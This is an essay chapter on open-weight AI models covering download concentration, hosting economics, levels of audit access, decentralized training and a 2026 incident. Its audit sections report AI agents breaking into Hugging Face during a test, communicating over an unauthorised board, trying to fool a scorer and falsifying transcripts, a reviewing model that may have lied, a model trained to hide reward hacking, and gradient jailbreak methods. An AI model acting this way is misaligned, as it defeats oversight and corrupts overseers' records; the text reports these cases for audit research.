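*Economies of Open Intelligence* provides the best evidence on who makes the models that people download. It covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. With access to the site's internal records, the researchers counted at most one download per user per day. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, and this cutoff removed more than half of the models but only 2.4% of the downloads. Automated software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses, so many of the results count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. The researchers also had annotators record the details of 2,875 of the most popular models.

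They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares. If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, the index is:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

A monopoly scores 1, and a market with very many small developers scores close to 0. If twenty developers with a 1% share each replaced the smallest of the three developers, the index would fall only to about 0.34, because squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the largest developers.

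In 2021 the index was roughly 0.3 to 0.6, depending on whether you count developers or countries. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads until late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. The change began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, for which thousands of people made adapters for particular artistic styles. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% to 37%, while the share held by individuals with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%.

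Concentration began to rise again in 2025. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%, the first time China had led. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for about 14% of downloads.

Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models had over 22%. They quantise a model, convert it to the formats used by programs for personal computers, and publish the result. Their popularity suggests that many people run models at home, though mostly small ones. The median download in 2025 had only 406 million weights, which would fit on a phone, although the mean was 20.8 billion.

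Downloaders also now learn less about how developers made the models. Models with undisclosed training data accounted for 43% of downloads in 2025, up from 10% in 2022, and overtook models with available training data for the first time.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, as the researchers acknowledge. A hosting company can download Kimi once and serve a million customers, while a student may download ten models and never run them. The records also end before most of the very large open-weight models of 2026 came out. They show that people download models from a much wider range of developers than before, but not whose machines do most of the computing.

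### Why most users of large models rent

Nobody publishes a count of how many people rent open-weight models and how many run their own, but hosting companies' volumes suggest that renting is normal for large models. Cloutier and colleagues report that the hosting company Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

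Hosts have a large cost advantage because their users can share a machine. To generate one token for one user, a chip has to fetch the active weights from memory, then does fairly little arithmetic with them. A host batches requests from many users and fetches the weights once for the whole batch.

Ergo, for example, needs at least eight H100s, whose combined memory could barely hold it. At the Olmo team's price, they rent for $16 an hour. One person receiving 50 tokens per second gets 180,000 tokens in an hour. Amazon charges 54 cents for that much output from Ergo, plus a charge for input text. Someone who rents the machine therefore pays about thirty times as much for the output, unless they can share it with dozens of colleagues.

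Falling prices also favour renting. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of a given level of performance on standard tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year. If that continued, a customer who wanted only today's performance could rent it forever for about six to eight times today's monthly bill. Mozilla's figures for GPT-4-level models imply a slower fall of about threefold a year, which would make the total eleven times the monthly bill. A machine bought only to save money therefore has to pay for itself quickly, as Ellis's card did. But the trend may not continue, and DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices in August 2026. A buyer can also run better models on the same machine later.

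Renting open-weight models resembles using the time-sharing services of the 1960s in that the owner of the machine sets the price, sees customers' requests unless it promises not to, and decides when to retire a model. But customers can usually move to another host and keep the same model, subject to the licence.

Companies are also buying the services that connect users with models. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which lets developers reach hundreds of models through one connection, for a reported $7.5 billion. In September Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, now also owns the main site for distributing weights. It has an interest in keeping open models easy to get, since they need chips, but it could steer users toward models and software that work best on its own chips. Anyone can copy the files to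 another site, which limits its power to steer them.

### Why fewer open models reach production

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their software. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that only 51% of those using open models ran them in production (in software that customers or staff rely on), compared with 63% of those using closed models.

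| Obstacle for developers using open models | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Cost of infrastructure or computing | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major obstacle | 12% |

SlashData attributes the gap to the work of running a model, which the developer of a closed model does for its customers. It doubts that money is the main obstacle, because large companies have more money than small businesses but do only slightly better with open models. The production rate for open models was 57% at large companies and 53% at small businesses. For closed models, it was 73% at large companies and 54% at small businesses.

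That seems partly right, but cost is still the top obstacle. Large companies may also have stricter security rules, and closed providers usually supply the certifications needed to meet them. Performance ranks low as an obstacle, but this is weak evidence that open models perform well enough, since developers who found them too weak may never have adopted them. Mozilla also campaigns for open source, which could bias its survey, though the main finding is unfavorable to open source.

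The figures for small businesses are the most relevant to condition 1. Small firms that tried an open model were about as likely to end up relying on it (53%) as those that tried a closed one (54%). The survey does not show how many of the firms that tried open models ran them on their own machines.

### Could many small models replace a large one?

Personal computers took over much of the work of mainframes, and some people expect networks of small models to do the same to large ones. This idea has two versions, and the evidence for them is very different.

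In the modest version, small models take over the tasks that never needed a large one. Personal computers spread this way. An accountant could prepare a budget in a spreadsheet without the company's mainframe, even though a PC couldn't handle a bank's transactions. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes software for building apps, told Gillin that firms using frontier models for everything were "chartering a jet to cross the street". The head of DevRev, which sells customer-support software, said that open-weight models were almost as accurate as frontier ones on its own test of office tasks. Both executives have products to sell, but Amazon's scores for professional work also support their claims.

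A more ambitious claim is that many small models working together can do what only a large one can do now. Long tasks make this difficult. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Dividing the steps among several such models doesn't improve that rate unless one of them, or another program, catches the mistakes.

Repeated attempts can help when a machine can check the answers. Inkling 2 Small solved 6% of Amazon's very long tasks. If every attempt at every task had an independent 6% chance, then twenty attempts and a perfect checker would give:

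1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%

This is almost Fable 5.2's score, but the assumption is probably badly wrong. The model can more likely solve a few of the tasks fairly reliably and has almost no chance at the rest, in which case further attempts add little. Small models trained on similar text also tend to make similar mistakes, so a vote among them corrects fewer errors than you might hope. Perfect checkers exist for some mathematics and programming, but not for most office work.

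The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are trained together, and the model chooses among them again for each token, so they cannot work as a network of separate small models on different people's computers. Networks of small machines eventually replaced many mainframes, but Google and other internet companies built their networks from thousands of cheap computers with PC parts and kept them in their own data centres.

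## What outsiders can audit at each level of access

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can experiment on its inner workings, while a customer of a proprietary model has to judge it by its answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this difference largely determines how much an audit can establish. They distinguish four main kinds of access:

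- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each token.
- White-box access covers the weights themselves, so the auditor can fine-tune the model and observe its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each request.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the model, including training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests.

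Auditors can have outside-the-box access, such as to a developer's records, without access to the model's weights, or the reverse. For example, people who download Kimi K3.1 Pro get all of its weights but hardly any of Moonshot's records.

| What the auditor has | What it makes possible | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an API | Running tests and searching for inputs that cause failures | Why the model fails, and failures nobody tested for |
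| Fine-tuning through an API | Checking whether suppressed abilities return | What changed inside the model |
| Weights | Stronger attacks, and study of the model's internal activity | What the developer trained it on |
| Training data and code | Tracing behaviour to documents and design decisions | How a company uses the model |
| Internal records | Investigating incidents, unreleased models and the developer's own tests | Whatever the developer withholds |

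### What queries and fine-tuning can show

Queries can be enough to prove that a problem exists, even without access to a system's code. Brookings gives the example of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found racial and gender bias in commercial face-analysis systems in 2018. They submitted photographs of 1,270 people to three companies' systems, which guessed each person's sex. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

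Showing that a problem is absent is much harder. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of that happening would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The auditor can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail tens of thousands of times daily. The estimate also assumes that users send the same kinds of request as the auditor, but people who want to misuse a model send different ones. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much either. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

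Fine-tuning access helps auditors tell whether a model cannot do something or merely refuses to. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this training. An auditor who sees only refusals through an API may therefore underestimate what the model could do after someone modifies it.

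Fine-tuning can also reveal unexpected behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time. The researchers could not examine GPT-4o's weights or activations to find out why. Other researchers produced the same effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose weights are open. This access let them identify a pattern in the model's activations and remove most of the bad behaviour by subtracting that pattern.

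### What weights add

Weights make it easier to find inputs that break a model. An attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to the input, then changes the input, rather than the weights as in training, in the direction that makes a forbidden answer more likely. A program can adjust each pixel of an image slightly, but words have to be replaced whole, so with text it uses the slopes to pick promising replacements and tries them. The resulting text often looks like gibberish that human testers would be unlikely to think of.

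These attacks also help people audit models they can't download. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on open models and then tried them on the proprietary ones.

Inspecting a model's activations can provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from queries alone. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor testing whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries, the auditor can only compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users. With access to the weights, the auditor can also train a small classifier to predict from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to users' politics, though a better classifier might succeed.

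In 2025, Anthropic directly tested how much access helps auditors. It trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers and to conceal this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only API access failed. This result strongly supports Casper and colleagues' view, but the test covered only four teams and one model. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws, which probably made the problem easier to find than it would be in a real audit.

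### A worked question: had the model seen the test?

A model may score high on a test because it is capable, or because the test questions were in its training data. An auditor's options for checking this depend on their level of access.

With queries alone, the auditor can write new questions in the same style and compare the scores. The new questions may turn out harder by accident, so the auditor also needs a model whose developer finished training it before anyone published the old test. Suppose the results are:

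| | Old test | New test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under audit | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Model older than the test | 62% | 59% | 3 points |

The new test seems to be about 3 points harder, which leaves 7 points that may come from the model having seen the old questions. The margin of error on those 7 points is roughly 4 points either way with 2,000 questions in each test, but more than 7 with 500, in which case the auditor could not rule out chance.

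The auditor can also give the model part of each test question and ask it to finish the rest. In a 2025 study, researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in a popular mathematics test, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. A Llama model of similar size did so 3.8% of the time. On questions published after the Qwen model came out, Qwen's rate fell to zero. Qwen had almost certainly seen the test, but the auditor can't tell from this how much of its score came from memory, or whether Alibaba included the questions on purpose, since copies of them are all over the web.

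In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed a more rigorous check that uses token probabilities. If a model wasn't trained on a test, the published order of the questions should be no more likely than any other order to get the highest probability. The auditor calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole test in its published order, then in 99 random orders. For a model that wasn't trained on the test, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. Anyone with the weights can run this check, but many APIs don't provide the necessary probabilities. The check also misses cases where the training data contained the questions separately or in paraphrase.

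An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test's questions. Suppose 100 of a test's 500 questions appear there, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 85% of the others. Its overall score is 87%, but 85% is probably a better estimate of its ability. Some of the gap may also arise because the questions in the data are easier, since well-known problems get copied more. If the developer has published checkpoints, the auditor can check whether scores on those questions jumped after the model was trained on them. Proving that this exposure raised the scores would require retraining the model without those questions, which few auditors could afford.

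### Tracing answers to training data

The Allen Institute for AI released a tool in 2025, OLMoTrace, that does this kind of search for any answer its OLMo models give. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longer and more unusual runs, since a match on a common phrase is uninformative.
3. It retrieves documents that contain those runs and ranks them by how closely they resemble the whole answer.

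The search takes a few seconds even though the data holds over 4 trillion tokens. The tool's index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the tool looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 42 steps are enough to search 4 trillion positions.

With a tool that matches a model's answers to text in its training data, a user can check, for example, whether a surprising fact appears on a reliable page or in a joke on a forum. But a match does not prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the fact from paraphrases, which the tool does not find. Outsiders cannot build such a tool for Kimi K3.1 Pro or Claude because they don't have the training data.

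### Research that depends on commercial models

Scientists who use a proprietary model in an experiment depend on the developer to keep it available. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) measures how common this dependence is in research on language processing. The study covers all 74,029 papers published from 2018 to June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. The researchers used Gemma 4, an open-weight model, to list the models used in each paper. They checked 100 papers by hand and found the lists 94.6% accurate. They then matched the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three main commercial providers, to the companies' own retirement dates.

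They found that 20,575 papers used at least one closed model from these companies, including nearly half of all papers since 2023. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of them. Much of what the field believes about language models in general may therefore be knowledge about OpenAI's models in particular.

| Papers using closed models from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used at least one OpenAI model | 19,619 | 95% |
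| Used a version the provider has since deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| Used a version the provider has shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Used only closed models that providers have shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

A deprecated model is one its provider has marked for retirement, though it may still work for a while. Once the provider shuts it down, nobody can rerun a published experiment on it through an official service. Others can still examine the paper's reasoning and any outputs the researchers saved, or try the experiment on a different model. But if the new result differs, they can't tell whether the original was wrong or the models behave differently.

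Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. When a paper named only "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole product line, so some individual matches are uncertain. They regard their totals as minimums because many mentions remained unmatched. They note that some services claiming to offer a leading model may supply a different one. They recommend that authors report the exact version, how they accessed it, and how others could check the result after the model is no longer available.

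Developers can't withdraw open weights in this way, and more than half of the papers since 2023 used at least one open-weight model.

### Why weights are not enough

Most of those researchers used small models. In Dong and colleagues' sample, the median size was 8 billion weights, and models with more than 70 billion were concentrated in far fewer institutions. Kimi K3.1 Pro is several hundred times the size of the typical model in these studies.

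Computing gradients or fine-tuning all the weights takes even more memory than running the model. A university can save memory by using a 4-bit copy, but then it is auditing a slightly different model from the one a company runs at full precision. Few people have the skills to do this work, and companies hire most of them. Publishing a frontier model's weights therefore gives everyone permission to audit it, but only a few groups can do so thoroughly.

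Auditing is also difficult because people mostly use models inside products, where the surrounding software affects the answers and the model may differ from the published one. Muse Spark Open received extra safety training, so an auditor who found it safe would learn little about the safety of Meta's paid service.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access, since it provides evidence about the system people actually use. Its claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice is too strong, because a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. But the basic point seems right, so auditors need to query the product as well as inspect the weights, though neither gives them access to a company's internal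 records.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Outsiders could not have tested it through an API or downloaded it. They needed OpenAI's permission to see the records of what it had done.

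OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

| Term | What METR received |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, after an initial plan for two days |
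| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Records | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| The main model | No access; OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work |

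The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small successful attempts in roughly 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

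METR's method shows why auditors need some control over which records they see. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out the limits of this sample, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts covering agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

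Even so, three people could not read it all. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, one person reading day and night would need about 15 years. The investigators relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran it with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol had taken part in the incident. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

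The agreed questions left out some of the most important matters, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. METR also did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment, and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. But it acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that worry about discouraging future invitations affected some of its editing decisions.

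US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to ask whether the company had restricted the audit, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the audit's terms. The letter also described how other researchers, who had no special access, had found nearly 20,000 posts, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on an abandoned German website. An audit that depends on the company's permission can miss things outside its agreed scope, even when they are in public view.

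METR's report is still far better than having only the company's account. OpenAI extended the visits when METR asked for more data, and it provided the agents' unedited reasoning, which outsiders almost never see. The Decoder reported that METR had called, before it began this work, for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

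### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details or link the dismissals to METR.

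The researchers dispute this, and each gives a different account of the reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
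- Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press. They say the company was still developing its rules for working with investigators during the incident, and they fear it will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

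Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence behind OpenAI's decision. A company has to protect secrets that people could misuse or competitors could copy. But an on-site auditor learns a great deal from employees, who are likely to say less if they don't know what could get them fired. Clear written rules on working with outside organisations, which the researchers requested, would help whichever account is right.

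### Deep access without public release

Casper and colleagues argue that chosen auditors can examine a model thoroughly while the weights stay on the developer's machines, and they describe three kinds of safeguard. They don't conclude that developers must publish their weights.

One technical safeguard is an API that could run an auditor's program on the weights and return only the results. The auditor could develop the program on a mock model before submitting it to run on the real one. The developer would have to control what comes back, because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. A more flexible option is for auditors to work at the developer's offices under physical security. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Contracts and laws can also bind auditors to secrecy and independence,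 as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues note that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since rival labs regularly try to hire them.

OpenAI is now trying on-site assessments. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced its work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including during training and internal use. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

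In some ways this goes deeper than any open release, because downloading a model doesn't let anyone watch its training or internal use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and critics mostly object that the programme offers less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought it fell far short of the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the pledge, but welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

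The reply to advocates of open release is therefore partly convincing. Secure access can give a few auditors more than the weights alone would, with less risk of misuse. But the developer chooses those auditors and can decline to invite them back, whereas anyone with enough chips can study Kimi K3.1 Pro and publish the results without Moonshot's permission. Secure access would be a better substitute for open release if someone other than the developer chose the auditors and set their questions.

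### What companies disclose and what the law can require

Auditors would depend less on companies' cooperation if companies published more. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities released in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the researchers had added new criteria and companies, so the fall is not due only to greater secrecy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, compute, and how people use their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all scored below average even though they had published model weights.

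Independent testers can do some work without a company's help, but many companies' terms forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which testers need to try. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly. Companies would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, with an independent body to decide who qualifies or to hear appeals. This would protect testers from retaliation but would not give them deeper access. Blumenthal wants to go further, and says his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make independent audits compulsory.

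The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That provision does not mention weights, so a company might dispute whether the Commission can inspect them. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

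Under the Act, the Commission could begin using these powers on 2 August 2026. They address the main weakness of METR's investigation, because the company being audited would no longer decide whether the audit happens or which questions it covers. But the Act mainly concerns models put on the European market, so it is less clear how far the Commission could investigate an internal prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

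## Training on pooled and public computers

Free software spread partly because hundreds of people could each write a piece of it on their own computers (condition 5). If thousands of people could each do a piece of a training run, nobody would need to rent $700 million worth of chips. Engineers can split training over the internet, but the largest such runs have used about a thousandth of the compute used to train a frontier model. More conventionally, governments can buy large computers and let researchers share them.

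### Why the chips sit close together

The simplest way to split a training run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of text. It calculates the slope of the loss for every weight, and the groups average their slopes before adjusting their weights. This keeps the copies identical, but at every step the groups must exchange as many numbers as the model has weights.

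For Olmo 3's larger model, those numbers take up about 64 gigabytes, and the team's cluster completed a step roughly every six seconds. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) puts the fastest links between servers in a data centre at 3.2 terabits per second, enough to move 64 gigabytes in about a sixth of a second. A 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take almost an hour and a half. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a 671-billion-weight model this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

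Large models also don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across chips, which exchange intermediate results within every training step.

Because every chip waits for the others, one failure can stop the run. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace the broken part and restart from a saved copy. A run that depended on volunteers, who switch their machines off whenever they like, would spend most of its time restarting.

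### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") is a method from Google DeepMind that lets groups of chips train separately for long stretches. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a set of "workers", each with its own chips and its own portion of the data. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every worker starts from the same shared weights.
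2. Each worker trains its copy for, say, 500 ordinary steps without contacting the others, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each worker compares its final weights with the ones it started from and sends the change.
4. The system averages the changes from all the workers.
5. An outer update applies the average to the shared weights, along with some of the movement from earlier rounds. Every worker downloads the result and starts again.

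Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.50, and two workers finish with 0.46 and 0.42. They lowered it by an average of 0.06, so the simplest outer update sets it to 0.44. An outer update with momentum lowers it a little further if earlier rounds also lowered it.

The saving is easy to calculate. A model with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes, or 160,000 megabits. At 100 megabits per second, one exchange takes:

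160,000 ÷ 100 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Exchanging after every step would add 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, to each step. Exchanging after every 500 steps adds an average of about 3 seconds per step. If a step takes 23 seconds, as it did in one run of this size, training slows by about 14%. Common ways of averaging send roughly twice as much data, but compression can more than offset the increase.

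Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo mainly on a model with 150 million weights, using eight workers. The model reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 15.02. An ordinary run with the same amount of compute reached a slightly worse 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. The result was encouraging, but the largest model they tried had only 400 million weights.

Later work found that the performance loss grows with the number of workers. Epoch AI interprets that work as showing that going from one worker to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the compute by a third. If the pattern continued to 10,000 workers, which is a long extrapolation, they would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce the same model.

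### What people have trained over the internet

| Run | Year | Weights | Training tokens | Participants | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 providers, with up to 112 H100s at once | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | About 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, with about 17 contributing to a typical round | About 5 × 10²³ |
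| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributed machines | 3 × 10²² |

The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant come from the usual rule for estimating training compute. Even Covenant-72B, the largest, used about half as much compute as Olmo 3, which a non-profit trained on one cluster.

INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, showed that DiLoCo works at a useful size. Servers in five countries trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then took one to seven minutes to average their changes, which they sent at 8 bits per number. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the chips were busy 83% of the time with servers on several continents, and 96% with all of them in the United States.

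Consilience 40B was a much larger run by Nous Research, but the model performed poorly. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, tested a version of it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. It scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. Nous said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run had shown that training over the internet works at this scale, and that it was moving "from provability to performance". It turned to smaller experiments and to fine-tuning models that others had pretrained. It later trained its Hermes 4.3 model twice, once in the ordinary way and once across 24 machines on its network, to check that the method was ready for regular use.

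Covenant-72B did much better, scoring 67.1% on the same exam. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%, though it scored higher than Covenant-72B on several other tests. Participants sent only the largest 1/64 of their changes to the model, at 2 bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then synchronised in about 70 seconds. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described the result as a model you would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

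Anyone could join Covenant's training run without approval and earn rewards through a blockchain network called Bittensor, so participants could cheat to collect them. A program tested a sample of the submitted changes to see whether each one reduced the model's errors. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. A change copied from another participant would not help more on the copier's assigned text than on other text.

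But "anyone" meant anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. Eight of the older H100s cost about $200,000, so the run was within reach of small companies and well-funded enthusiasts but still did not meet Condition 1, an affordable machine.

Pluralis-8B came closer to using home computers. Pluralis Research divided the model's layers into seven stages, and each contributed machine, usually with a consumer graphics card, held one stage. Text passed through the seven stages in order over the internet. The team compressed the signals between stages a hundredfold, and machines holding the same stage averaged a random 5% of their weights every 20 steps. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run did 63% as much training as an ordinary H100 cluster with the same combined chip power would have done.

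Contributors still relied heavily on Pluralis. The company ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines and kept four of its own in each middle stage. Its software controlled who could join, required a fast connection, and assigned each machine to a stage.

### What contributors control

Avraham and colleagues say that in their system no single party holds the complete weights. But Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved copies of the run, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model. The longer-term plan is to stop anyone from extracting the weights, so that the model's value stays with the network that trained it. That could give contributors a reason to take part, but it is quite different from open release, because they would own a share of a model they couldn't download and run.

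Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network it had used, in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*. Covenant alleged that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, had suspended payments to its project. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported that Steeves said he had no power to do so and denied forcing Covenant out. Whoever is right, spreading the chips among many owners did not settle who controlled the network.

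So condition 5 holds for the computation, with some loss of efficiency, but hardly at all for the decisions. People who lend graphics cards to a training run supply electricity and chip time, while the organiser chooses the data and the design. By contrast, someone who writes a Linux driver chooses what to work on, can test it alone, and understands what they have added.

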